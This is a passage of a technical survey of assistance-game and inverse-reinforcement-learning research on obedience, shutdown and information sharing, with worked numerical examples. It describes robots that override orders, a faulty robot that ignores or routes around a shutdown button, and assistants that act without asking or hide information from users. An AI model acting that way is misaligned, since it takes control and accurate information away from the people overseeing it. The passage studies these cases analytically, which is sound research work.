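*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) replaces the switch with a series of orders. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot either obeys or takes a different action. Her preferences stay the same, but her orders contain Boltzmann noise. Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always obeys with one that infers $\theta$ by IRL from all her orders so far and takes the best action for the posterior mean. They prove that the second robot never does worse on average, and that the two behave identically only if she is perfectly rational.

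The kitchen example from the first section shows why. With a reliability of 1, each request for coffee multiplies the odds that the woman prefers coffee by $e$, about 2.7, and each request for tea divides them by $e$. Suppose she has asked for coffee three times and now asks for tea. The odds that she prefers coffee are then $e^2$ to 1, a probability of about 88%. If the right drink is worth 2 and the wrong one 1, the robot expects 1.88 from bringing coffee and 1.12 from doing as she says, so it brings coffee.

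As the robot learns more from the human, her latest order has less effect on what it does. In the limit, it obeys only orders to do what it would have done anyway. The robot eventually benefits a less reliable human more, but it takes longer to learn from her.

All this assumes that the robot's model is right. Suppose she drinks tea when she has a sore throat, but the model doesn't include sore throats. The robot then overrides a sensible order with 88% confidence. Milli and colleagues find that a robot is less obedient than it should be when its model lacks features the person cares about, and more obedient when its model has superfluous ones. They recommend erring towards models with more features.

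Whether the robot obeys also depends on how it estimates $\theta$. A robot that uses the posterior mean and starts with a 20% probability for coffee still assigns tea the higher probability after one order for coffee, so it brings tea. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the $\theta$ that makes her orders so far most likely, ignores the prior and brings coffee. Milli and colleagues prove that, given a sensible bound on the size of $\theta$, a maximum likelihood robot obeys a first order whenever some $\theta$ would make that order the best one. It is also less sensitive to mistakes about her reliability. The posterior-mean robot would switch to coffee if its designer had set her reliability at 3, while the maximum likelihood robot brings coffee either way.

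A maximum likelihood robot normally obeys first orders, so if it refuses them, its model probably lacks a feature, and it can fall back on obedience. Milli and colleagues want robots that eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but for now they want the approximations to err on the side of obedience.

In this model, the human never chooses an order to teach the robot something, and the robot infers the human's preferences by ordinary IRL. The conflict between obedience and value therefore also arises in single-agent models, once the human can give an order that the robot is free to refuse.

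### A plus sign in the wrong place

The theorems about switches and orders assume that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops this assumption. In its game, $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error, a plus sign in place of the minus. This robot expects the risky action to be worth $2 + 52\theta$, which is 2 or 54, and doesn't consider that its formula could be wrong.

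When a faulty robot takes the risky path, the human can order it to shut down before any harm is done. The robot treats the order as evidence about $\theta$, as the theory prescribes. But continuing looks better to it than shutdown, which is worth 0, under either value of $\theta$, so nothing it infers about $\theta$ can change its decision. It concludes that she gave the order by mistake. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and $\theta = 1$, and those games alone subtract 2.5 from the average payoff. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever she does.

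Carey then tries to repair the robot. Suppose the designer hard-wires it to obey a shutdown order. The human can now order the safe action first and shut the robot down if it disobeys. A working robot complies, for a reward of 1. A faulty one takes the risky path and is shut down, for a reward of 0. The average is 0.9. But if some route avoids the state in which the button works, the faulty robot takes that route because the human might press the button. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. Another scheme, utility indifference, gives it exactly the reward it expected from continuing. In the simple version that Carey tests, this works if the detour slightly lowers the robot's reward and fails if the detour slightly raises it, for instance because the robot can put the button's parts to another use.

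*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reads the result as showing that trouble can arise when a designer badly specifies the robot's prior uncertainty about the reward. That reading is correct for this example. Suppose the robot assigns a sign error its true probability of 10%, and 1% of the time the human errs by choosing at random between continuing and shutdown. Her shutdown order then raises the robot's probability that continuing is worth −50 from 5% to about 91%, so the robot stops.

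Carey argues that to be safe in general, a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. No computer can carry out that reasoning exactly, and every approximation could introduce a bug. Milli and colleagues propose letting a robot follow a person's orders for a while and take over only if its model predicts those orders well. Carey shows that an error can pass this check. In his example, a robot whose code doesn't distinguish a good action from a bad one predicts the orders perfectly, takes over and performs the bad action every time. He prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a robot with no incentive to remove it.

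Carey has the better argument on the practical question. People install an off switch in case the rest of the design fails, and a theorem that assumes a correct prior doesn't cover that situation. But his result doesn't favor IRL. His robot is a Bayesian IRL learner that treats the human as a nearly perfect expert, and cleverer teaching couldn't help it. Even the pragmatic assistant in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* had to start by assigning the truth a nonzero probability. Carey's faulty robot assigns it zero, and no way of interpreting the human's orders can raise that.

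### An assistant that knows something she doesn't

In the models so far, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation. The payoffs are correct and shared, the human is perfectly rational, and the robot can ask her without penalty.

In the leading example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. Another program has written the deletion code, which is either legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following.

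| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running anything. A user on version 1.0 says no because running it would have an average payoff of −1, while a user on version 2.0 says yes because the average payoff would be +2. The pair earns 1 on average.

If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the user gives the same answers as before. The average payoff is now $(3-1)/2 = 1$ for legacy code and $(0+5)/2 = 2.5$ for modern code, or 1.75 overall. Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well. The best possible assistant therefore acts without consulting a perfectly rational human half the time, and in half of those cases it does something she would have stopped if she had known what it knew.

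This is because the user can't judge a request well without knowing what kind of code it concerns. If she is on version 1.0 and refuses everything, she loses the +3 from legacy code. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking her, the pair gets that +3 but occasionally gets −1 instead.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer if its observations tell it nothing the human doesn't already know, and that it never needs to defer if the reverse is true. The original game is an example of the first case. Deference does not increase steadily as the human learns more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the user sees only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks and the pair earns 1. When she sees the full number, the assistant stops asking about one of the two types of code and the pair earns 4/3. They would have earned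 7/6 if it had kept asking about both, so her new knowledge improved both policies but improved the less deferential one more.

Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask less often. In another example, it fixes bugs for a programmer who is either a novice or an expert, and it should leave an expert's code alone unless there are many bugs. An assistant that can tell some bugs from many asks the programmer when there are only some, but one that can't tell goes ahead without asking in both cases.

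### Two messages for three situations

In the file-deletion game, if the assistant could tell the user what kind of code it has, it could always defer, and the pair would earn 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant able to communicate everything it observes can leave every decision to the human without any loss.

A limited communication channel is less reliable. In the example below, which simplifies theirs, the assistant sees one of three kinds of code and the user sees one of four kinds of system. All twelve combinations are equally likely.

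| Her system | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without any messages, the assistant should always ask. The user says yes only on system 4, and the payoffs over the twelve cases total 30, compared with 29.5 for running code C without asking.

Suppose the assistant can now send one of two messages with each request. Confusing A with B would lower the total a lot, so it uses one message for each, which leaves none for code C. If C shares B's message, the user on system 2 says yes to both and the user on system 3 says no to both, for a total of 39. If the assistant runs C without asking, the total is 39.5. The messages make requests about A and B far more valuable, and a request about C would make one of their messages ambiguous. With a third message, the assistant can defer every time, and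 the total rises to 41.5.

The example printed by Garber and colleagues has a 1 in place of the 1.5 used here, and with that figure an assistant that always asks does only as well as one that runs code C without asking. Their proof therefore doesn't quite show that deference must decline, but changing the 1 to 1.5 repairs it. They don't claim that such games are common, and they leave open how often the pattern arises outside constructed examples.

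### Hiding information from someone with the same goal

A human who makes poor use of information can be worse off for having it. Garber and colleagues consider a user who decides on her own observations alone, ignoring what the assistant's request implies. In one of their games, the payoff to her and the assistant is 1/3 if she sees her situation in full and 1/2 if she sees it only roughly, so the assistant would prefer her to see less. The extra detail makes her refuse a case that looks slightly bad on average, although the assistant would have screened out the bad half of it.

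In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study this possibility in games with many rounds, where each player sees only some of what happens. The assistant's action interferes with the human's observations if another available action would have had the same effects and reward but given her strictly more information. "Strictly more" means that she could reconstruct the less informative signal by adding noise to the more informative one, but not the reverse. They call this interference rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form correct probabilities about the world. They find three reasons for an assistant with exactly her goals to interfere.

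In the first case, the assistant hides observations because it has no other way to tell the user what it knows. A user lists the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, and will install one of them. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software but can't speak to her, so it removes the incompatible ones from the list. If two of the five available versions work, picking at random from the full list would give her a working one 40% of the time, while any version she picks from the edited list will work. She doesn't need to know that the assistant has edited the list.

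This seems to contradict a standard theorem that free information never hurts a single agent. The theorem holds because the agent can always ignore the information and do what it would have done anyway. With two players, the assistant's choice of what to hide is itself a signal. The full list gives her more information than a list cut at random. But if she knows that the assistant cuts exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer from the short list which versions will work, something she can't do from the full list.

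Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference a second time, for whole policies instead of single actions. An assistant's policy interferes if another policy would have the same effects on the world but give strictly more information to a human who knows which policy the assistant follows. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair without policy-level interference, which extends the single-agent theorem to two players who share a goal. They also prove that an assistant never needs to interfere at the level of single actions if it has no private information or can send the human everything it knows.

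A second reason is to learn the user's preferences. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine suits graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the make. Both machines on offer are ordinary, so her choice would reveal only her preference about make. The assistant will later have to choose a machine for her, so it changes the display to make one of them look like a graphics machine and watches which one she picks.

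This is interference by either definition, and most people would call it a trick. The policy-level theorem still holds, because another optimal pair exists in which the assistant shows the truth and she uses her choice as a code, picking the first machine if she generally prefers graphics machines and the second if she doesn't. But she would have to give up her small preference and follow a convention nobody has explained to her. If she picks the machine she likes better, the assistant's best response is the trick. The assistant no longer needs the trick once both sides can send messages.

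The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that only identifies the better setting. With the summary, she compares an average of 4 with 0. If she is Boltzmann-rational with a reliability of 1, she chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets an average value of 3.93. With the manual, she knows whether the right setting is worth 1 or 7, and when it is worth 1 she errs 27% of the time. Her average value is then 3.86, so the assistant withholds the manual.

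Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but length plays no part in the calculation. In the model, people are careless when they know that little is at stake, and the summary doesn't show them that little is at stake. Some people may behave this way, but the difference of 0.07 depends entirely on the Boltzmann formula, and this is the weakest of the three cases. The example doesn't conflict with the single-agent theorem, which concerns agents who make the best use of what they learn.

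Emmons and colleagues simulated a user choosing among five products to see how these motives trade off. Each product is worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The user sees the first number for every product, while the assistant sees the second number for some of them and can hide products from her. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the assistant had no private information, each hidden product lowered the average result. The more it knew, the more products it could usefully hide, up to a point, because hiding a product also prevents the user from using what she knows about it. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for her.

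### What the second player contributes, and when to insist on deference

Simpler models give the same answers as these assistance games, so the results don't give designers a safety reason to go back to them. In the file-deletion game, the user in the optimal pair says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, exactly as she would if she ignored the assistant. A designer who modeled her as a fixed policy in the environment, rather than as a player, would also get an assistant that runs legacy code without asking. The same is true of the edited list of CUDA versions, where the user simply picks from what she sees.

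The two-player analysis of the file-deletion game covers every policy the user could adopt, so it proves that even a cleverer or better-trained user would not get an assistant that always asks. In the example with the two computers, the same kind of analysis shows that the trick is a best response only to a naive user, and that the pair could do as well without it. A model that fixes the user's behaviour can't distinguish these two cases, which is evidence that a game is needed to state the problem fully. It is much weaker evidence that a game is needed to compute what the assistant should do.

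Finding the optimal pair of policies also becomes harder when the assistant, like the user, has private information. The problem is then a general Dec-POMDP, which Emmons and colleagues note is NEXP-hard. Garber and colleagues prove that even their game, in which each player acts at most once, is NP-hard to solve, but that the assistant's best response to a user who ignores it can be found in polynomial time.

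Whether the solutions are unsafe depends on how well the payoffs capture what the user wants. If the payoffs in the file-deletion table are what she cares about, running legacy code without asking serves her well, and requiring the assistant to ask lowers her average payoff by 0.75. But Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may fail to capture everything a person wants, in which case an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise it is a concern.

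Suppose that, in the paper's example, legacy code on version 2.0 doesn't fail gracefully and is worth −20, which the user knows and the designer doesn't. The assistant that runs legacy code without asking now earns an average of −3. If it always asked, the user would refuse every request, and they would earn 0. Requiring it to ask therefore lowers the average by 0.75 if the designer's figures are right and raises it by 3 if they contain this error, so the designer should impose the rule if the chance of the error is above 20%. The designer doesn't need this calculation if the assistant can also say which kind of code it has. It then asks every time, the user accepts only the code that suits her system, and they earn 2 whether or not the designer's figure was right.

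## Models in which the parties want different things

In all the games so far, the human and the assistant receive the same payoff. Even an assistant that hides products from a user does so to get her a better one. Economists usually assume instead that the parties want different things. In a principal-agent model, a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee. The employee has his own desires and knows things the employer doesn't, such as how hard he is working. The employer looks for a pay scheme that gives the employee a reason to do what she wants.

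Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered this model in 2016 and set it aside. They argued that employees have their own desires, but that in AI "misalignment arises entirely from the information asymmetry", because a designer who could characterise the correct reward function could program it into the machine. If they are wrong, an assistance game, which assumes identical payoffs, leaves out part of the alignment problem. So does IRL, since neither model allows the assistant interests of its own.

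### Rewards as incomplete contracts

The designer has to find the right reward function, and the machine then has to pursue it. The second step is trivial for a planner that takes the reward function as an input, like the solvers for assistance games. It is harder for a system that gets its behaviour from training. Training changes the system until it earns a lot of reward in the situations it meets, and several goals may produce the same behaviour there. A delivery robot trained in a building where the post room is next to the lift might learn to head for the post room or for the lift. It earns full reward either way, but if the post room moves, a robot that learned to head for the lift will go to the wrong place. This mismatch can arise even when the designer knows the right reward function, so more information about people's preferences wouldn't remove it. The designer then has the same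 problem as an IRL learner, which is to work out from behaviour which of several goals the robot has.

Two years after the CIRL paper, its first author moved somewhat closer to the economists' approach. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would align the agent's interests perfectly with the principal's by specifying the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. People can rarely write one, because they can't think of everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of what matters. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave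 points and never finished the race.

A designer who had foreseen this would have written a better reward function, so the boat is still a case of missing information. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that once training has begun with a particular reward function, the machine and the human can have a real conflict of interest, each pursuing its own reward even at the other's expense. They call such a system weakly strategic. A strongly strategic system might rewrite its reward function or manipulate people, and they call the lessons of economics for these systems more speculative.

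The amount of conflict needed to cause harm depends on the game. In the off-switch example, the plan is worth +4 to the human with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. If the robot also gets a private benefit $c$ whenever the plan goes ahead, acting at once is worth $0.4 + c$ to it, and waiting is worth $0.6(4+c) = 2.4 + 0.6c$. Waiting is better as long as $c$ is below 5, so the robot leaves its switch alone unless its private benefit outweighs the human's loss from the bad plan.

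Ignorance can also be hard to distinguish from conflict. Carey's faulty robot, with its misplaced plus sign, nominally shares the human's payoff but behaves exactly like a robot with a different payoff.

Some of the economists' remedies suit machines better than others. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer who can measure only part of a job may do better with weak incentives for that part. A teacher with a bonus for test scores neglects creative problem-solving, while one on a fixed salary does some of both. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car might need a weaker reward for speed if its designer cannot reliably reward courtesy to other drivers. But the fixed salary works because the teacher is willing to teach well without a bonus. Weakening the reward for speed does not by itself make a car courteous, so the designer must also reward courtesy, at least roughly.

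They also consider using an AI system's willingness to ask for human input as a sign of its alignment. A badly aligned system loses more from being overruled than a well-aligned one does, so it also loses more by asking regularly. They acknowledge, however, that a system could ask often about matters where it already agrees with people and stay quiet about the rest.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal is a conjecture that any robust solution will have to let the machine draw on outside norms to fill the gaps in its instructions. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that nobody mentioned, because courts, custom and her own reputation add terms to the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. If this conjecture is right, even a two-player game is too small a model, because third parties supply much of what the two players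 leave unsaid.

### Advice from someone with a small bias

Conflicting interests also limit what people and machines can tell each other. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a game in which an informed sender advises a receiver, whose decision affects both. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture covers a version with simple payoffs, which one can apply to the heating in a rented flat.

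Suppose a landlord installs an assistant that weighs a tenant's comfort against the cost of fuel. The best balance is at setting $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the tenant knows $\theta$, because only she knows how cold the flat is. The assistant picks a setting $y$ and loses $(y-\theta)^2$. The tenant always wants a setting 0.1 higher than $\theta$, so she loses $(y-\theta-0.1)^2$. She can send the assistant any message, and sending it adds nothing to her loss.

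If the assistant believed every number the tenant sent, she would report $\theta + 0.1$. If it learned to subtract 0.1, she would add 0.2, and so on. A model fitted to the tenant's past reports becomes out of date as soon as the assistant acts on it, so the fixed-human reduction fails here.

The tenant can still credibly say whether $\theta$ is low or high. Let the cut between the two be at $t$. After "low", the assistant's best setting is the midpoint $t/2$, and after "high" it is $(1+t)/2$. A tenant whose $\theta$ is exactly $t$ must be indifferent between the messages, so the setting she wants, $t + 0.1$, must lie halfway between those two:

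$$t + 0.1 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{t}{2} + \tfrac{1+t}{2}\right) = \tfrac{t}{2} + \tfrac14, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = 0.3.$$

The assistant therefore chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". The tenant has no incentive to lie because "high" is vague. If $\theta$ is 0.2, she would like 0.3, but saying "high" would get her 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is.

A third message is impossible because the same condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three intervals would have lengths $d$, $d+0.4$ and $d+0.8$, which add up to more than 1 even if $d$ is zero. In general, $k$ informative messages require a bias below $1/(2k(k-1))$, which is 1/4 for two messages and 1/12 for three.

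| What happens | Assistant's average loss | Tenant's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant ignores her and chooses 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| She says "low" or "high" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| She reports $\theta$ truthfully and the assistant believes her | 0 | 0.01 |
| The assistant lets her choose the setting | 0.01 | 0 |

The tenant would be better off in the third row than in the second, but she can't get there because the assistant knows that she would exaggerate. Both of them are also better off in the last row than in the second. An assistant that wants something slightly different from its user can therefore do better, even by its own standard, by obeying her than by interpreting what she says. But when the bias is above about 0.29, the assistant would rather ignore her than obey her.

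When interests coincide, the bias is zero and this limit disappears. The tenant reports $\theta$ exactly, and the assistant has no reason to doubt her. The remaining obstacles are those already in assistance games, such as too few messages, human error, and conventions that don't match or never form. Crawford and Sobel prove, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns $\theta$ both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that in this equilibrium the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

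### An opponent who hides its goal

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a game with the same elements as the 2016 one, except that whatever one player gains, the other loses. The intended application is computer security, where the attacker knows what he is after and the defender has to work it out while protecting the network.

A small example shows what goes wrong with IRL. An attacker is equally likely to want payment records or control software, which are on separate servers. In each of two rounds, he attacks one server while the defender guards one. He earns 1 if he attacks the server he wants and she isn't guarding it, and 0 otherwise. She sees which server he attacked.

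A defender who relies on IRL assumes that the attacker goes straight for the server he wants, so in the second round she guards the one he attacked in the first. An attacker who expects this attacks the other server first and then takes the one he wants unopposed, for a total of 1. The defender does better by guarding a server at random in the first round and returning to the attacked server only with probability $q$. The attacker then expects $\tfrac12 + (1-q)$ if he goes straight for his target and $q$ if he feints. At $q = 3/4$ both equal 3/4, so he can't expect more than that whatever he does. His best plan is to choose his first target by tossing a coin. She then learns nothing from it about which server he wants, but his expected gain from the first round is halved.

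Neither reduction to a one-agent problem works here. A coordinator can't choose both policies to maximise a shared reward, because the parties don't share one. The defender can't treat the attacker as part of the environment either, because she needs his policy to apply Bayes' rule, and he gains by departing from whatever policy she assumes. Zhang and colleagues solve the problem with a second, "dual" game, in which the attacker picks $\theta$ himself and the defender tracks a number for each possible $\theta$ in place of its probability. This gives her a strategy that depends only on the states and actions she has seen. The three-quarters rule has the same property, because it limits his gains without requiring her to know his policy.

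The researchers tested an approximate solver on randomly generated networks of six to ten nodes. Attackers earned less against its defences than against those from multi-agent IRL, which infers rewards from past play and then treats them as fixed. The researchers argue that this is because an attacker can deceive for only so long before he has to go after what he wants. The comparison favours the new method, since the baseline suits attackers whose goals don't change and these attackers' goals did. The result is still some evidence that a two-player model can do better in practice when the other side is hostile.

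The zero-sum game is a worst case for alignment, since people and their assistants rarely have completely opposed goals. It fits best when the roles are reversed and people try to infer the goals of a trained system that might gain by hiding them.

### Several people and one assistant

An assistant with no interests of its own still meets conflict if it serves more than one person. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, give the assistant $N$ human principals with different reward functions. The assistant tries to maximise the sum of their rewards, while each person cares only about her own. (Whether even one person has a single true reward function is a separate dispute.)

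Suppose two flatmates demonstrate the temperatures they like, 18 and 22 degrees, and the assistant sets the average, 20. If the second flatmate demonstrates 26 instead, the average becomes 22, the temperature she wants. Fickinger and colleagues find the same weakness in a widely used family of IRL methods that match the average features of all the demonstrations. With $N$ people demonstrating, a manipulator aims for $N$ times the features she wants, minus the sum of the features the others have shown. She can compute her best false demonstration in polynomial time, so computational difficulty does not prevent the manipulation. An earlier workshop version of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* describes a simulation in which a person's best demonstration was honest alongside one partner and dishonest alongside another. The humans are therefore playing a game with each other even if the assistant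 is a fixed algorithm, and it is inaccurate to model each of them as an isolated expert.

Voting theory rules out a general repair. A mechanism is straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard proved that when preferences are unrestricted, every straightforward mechanism either allows only two possible outcomes, lets one person's choice decide the outcome, or is a random mixture of mechanisms of these two kinds. Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem by treating each demonstration as a vote and the assistant's behaviour as the result. Their argument assumes that the set of possible demonstrations is finite and that people care only about what the assistant does afterwards.

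The paper avoids the theorem by dropping the second assumption. As in the office-supplies game, a demonstration can be real work with its own results, in which case a human who lies loses some reward. The paper calls a mechanism "collegial" if the humans earn enough of the reward through their own actions.

Take three people who vote on three options by carrying one out. The assistant then repeats the most popular option, breaking ties at random. One person has chosen A and another B, and the third values A, B and C at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. If only the assistant's action matters to her, an honest choice of C produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average, while choosing B secures 0.4, so she misrepresents what she wants. If she also enjoys the result of her own demonstration, honesty is worth $0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83$ and lying only $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that counting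 the demonstration in this way reduces the share of possible preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth. (The workshop version gives a ninth as the share that demonstrating removes, but the geometry gives two ninths.)

Let $\beta$ now stand for the weight a person gives to her own demonstration relative to the assistant's action. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than $M$, they prove that every mechanism becomes straightforward once $\beta$ exceeds $M$. In a one-step task, this is because a lie loses her at least $\beta$ and gains her at most $M$. Someone with two equal favourites can still choose between them tactically, but either choice is honest.

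The condition is demanding because people want assistants that do most of the work. In the office-supplies game, the human made 2 items and the assistant made up to 100, the opposite of the balance a collegial mechanism needs. In the simulation by Fickinger and colleagues, the manipulator became honest only when $\beta$ was above 100. The idea looks more useful as advice about where to collect data. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released in 2016 that pranksters taught to post racist comments within a day. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where an offensive post has consequences for its author.

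Honest demonstrations don't give the assistant all the information it needs, either. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose a mechanism that carries out a person's choice only if she hasn't made it before, so she works down her list from the top and the assistant learns her whole ranking. The assistant then picks an option at random, giving highly ranked ones a better chance. With $m$ options, the ratio of the best possible total to the mechanism's average grows no faster than $\sqrt{m \log m}$ in the worst case. In the two-person example, the mechanism averages about 0.66, including the algorithm's random early stops. Picking uniformly at random would average 0.67, so the guarantee matters mainly when one option is far better than the rest.

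### Annotators who misreport

Gibbard's result also limits reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of reward learning that developers use to train language models. People compare pairs of outputs, and an algorithm infers their preferences and finds a policy that does well by those preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which the people who label the data want to steer the result.

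Their model has $k$ labelers. Each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the output, and each compares the same number $n$ of pairs of outputs, which she doesn't choose. An honest labeler makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on her true weights. A strategic one answers as if she had different weights, which she picks for their effect on the final policy. The algorithm should maximise the labelers' average reward, and it is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

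Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for learning from diverse preferences fail this test. For one method, they show that a single strategic labeler can, in the worst case, reduce the average reward to almost nothing when a near-maximal one was available. She does this by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for $k$ labelers can fall short of the best average value by at least $(k-1)/k$, however much data it has, and can guarantee at most a fraction $1/k$ of the best. Suppose that each of ten labelers has a favourite answer worth 1 to her and 0 to the others, and that a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. If the rule lets one labeler decide, even one drawn by lot, she picks her favourite and the average is 0.1. A rule that only ever considers two answers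 fails when both are worthless. By Gibbard's theorem, every strategyproof rule either belongs to one of these two kinds or combines them.

To do better, they assume that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their algorithm estimates each labeler's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under pessimistic assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. Suppose three labelers give long answers weights of +1, −1 and −1. Averaging these weights favors short answers, but if the first labeler claims +3, the average becomes positive and she gets long answers. The median is −1 in both cases, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

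But the median does not reflect how strongly labelers hold their preferences. If the first labeler's true weight is +3, long answers have the higher total, but the median still selects short ones. The algorithm can therefore approach the best policy only in populations where the median weight is close to the average.

Kleine Buening and colleagues bound what a labeler can gain by lying at roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$, times a factor for how well her comparisons cover the possible policies, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons she makes. With $k$ labelers, the shortfall in average reward is at most about $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$, with a similar factor on the second term. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second. With 10 features and 100 labelers, the first term is 0.32. Ignoring constants and the coverage factors, each labeler would have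 to make a million comparisons to bring the second term down to the same size. These are upper bounds, so the algorithm may need far less data in practice.

### What it costs honest parties to agree

Parties can also have different beliefs even when they want the same thing. Assistance games exclude this too, because both players start from the same prior $P_0$. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops this assumption and counts the messages that agents must exchange before they agree.

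In the simplest case, a human and a robot face one task with $D$ possible states. Each has its own prior over the states, and both want to estimate the same quantity, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state. They take turns sending messages, and each rules out the states that don't fit what it has heard. They agree when their estimates differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power and noiseless messages can manage this in a number of messages on the order of

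$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

The proof also assumes that each agent knows at the start which states the other can tell apart.

If twenty yes-or-no facts describe a state, $D$ is about a million. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, the second term is 10,000, so nearly all the messages come from the size of the task. Scott Aaronson had earlier proved that two agents with a common prior need only about $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2) = 1{,}000$ messages, ignoring constants, however large the task is. The shared prior in an assistance game is therefore a very strong assumption. For $M$ tasks and $N$ agents, the bound becomes $MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$, and going from two agents to four multiplies the second term by 128. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, from which he concludes that nothing can speed up alignment across exponentially many tasks or agents. He finds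 further exponential slowdowns when agents have limited computing power and noisy messages.

These agents are honest and want to agree, so the bounds don't cover the tenant who exaggerates. The bounds also measure what it takes to reach agreement, which an assistant may not need. Nayebi treats the 2016 game as a special case in which the two players tell each other what reward they expect, but in that game they only have to earn the reward. In the button game, if the players share a convention, one press is enough for the assistant to fetch the right colour, even if they began with quite different beliefs about which colour was more likely.

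## Arguments about what both approaches assume

Besides a shared prior, an assistance game makes many other assumptions, most of which come from IRL. Both models assume that the human has a reward function and knows it, that the designer can describe how her behaviour depends on it, and that the true function is among those the assistant considers. Critics have challenged each of these assumptions. It matters whether an objection applies to one model or both, because an objection that applies equally to both gives no reason to prefer either.

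### Two explanations of the same behaviour

Opposite accounts of what a person values can predict the same behaviour. A woman who chooses coffee over tea every morning may value coffee at 1 and tea at 0 and pick the better drink, or she may value tea at 1 and coffee at 0 and always pick the worse one. The second explanation is absurd, but it predicts exactly the same behaviour as the first in any kitchen.

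*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) generalizes this argument. In the paper, a planner $p$ is whatever turns a reward function $R$ into a policy, and it contains all of a person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees at most the policy $p(R)$ and has to recover both $p$ and $R$ from it. Any reward function will fit, because some planner turns it into the observed policy, such as one that ignores its input and always produces that policy. And if a pair $(p, R)$ fits, so does $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that does for any reward what $p$ would do for its negative, because the two minus signs cancel.

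The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry for a single choice. If the grinder has value 2, the teapot has value 1 and $\beta = 1$, she takes the grinder with probability 0.73. The probability is the same if the values are −2 and −1 and $\beta = -1$. In IRL, only the designer's decision that $\beta$ is positive rules out the second reading.

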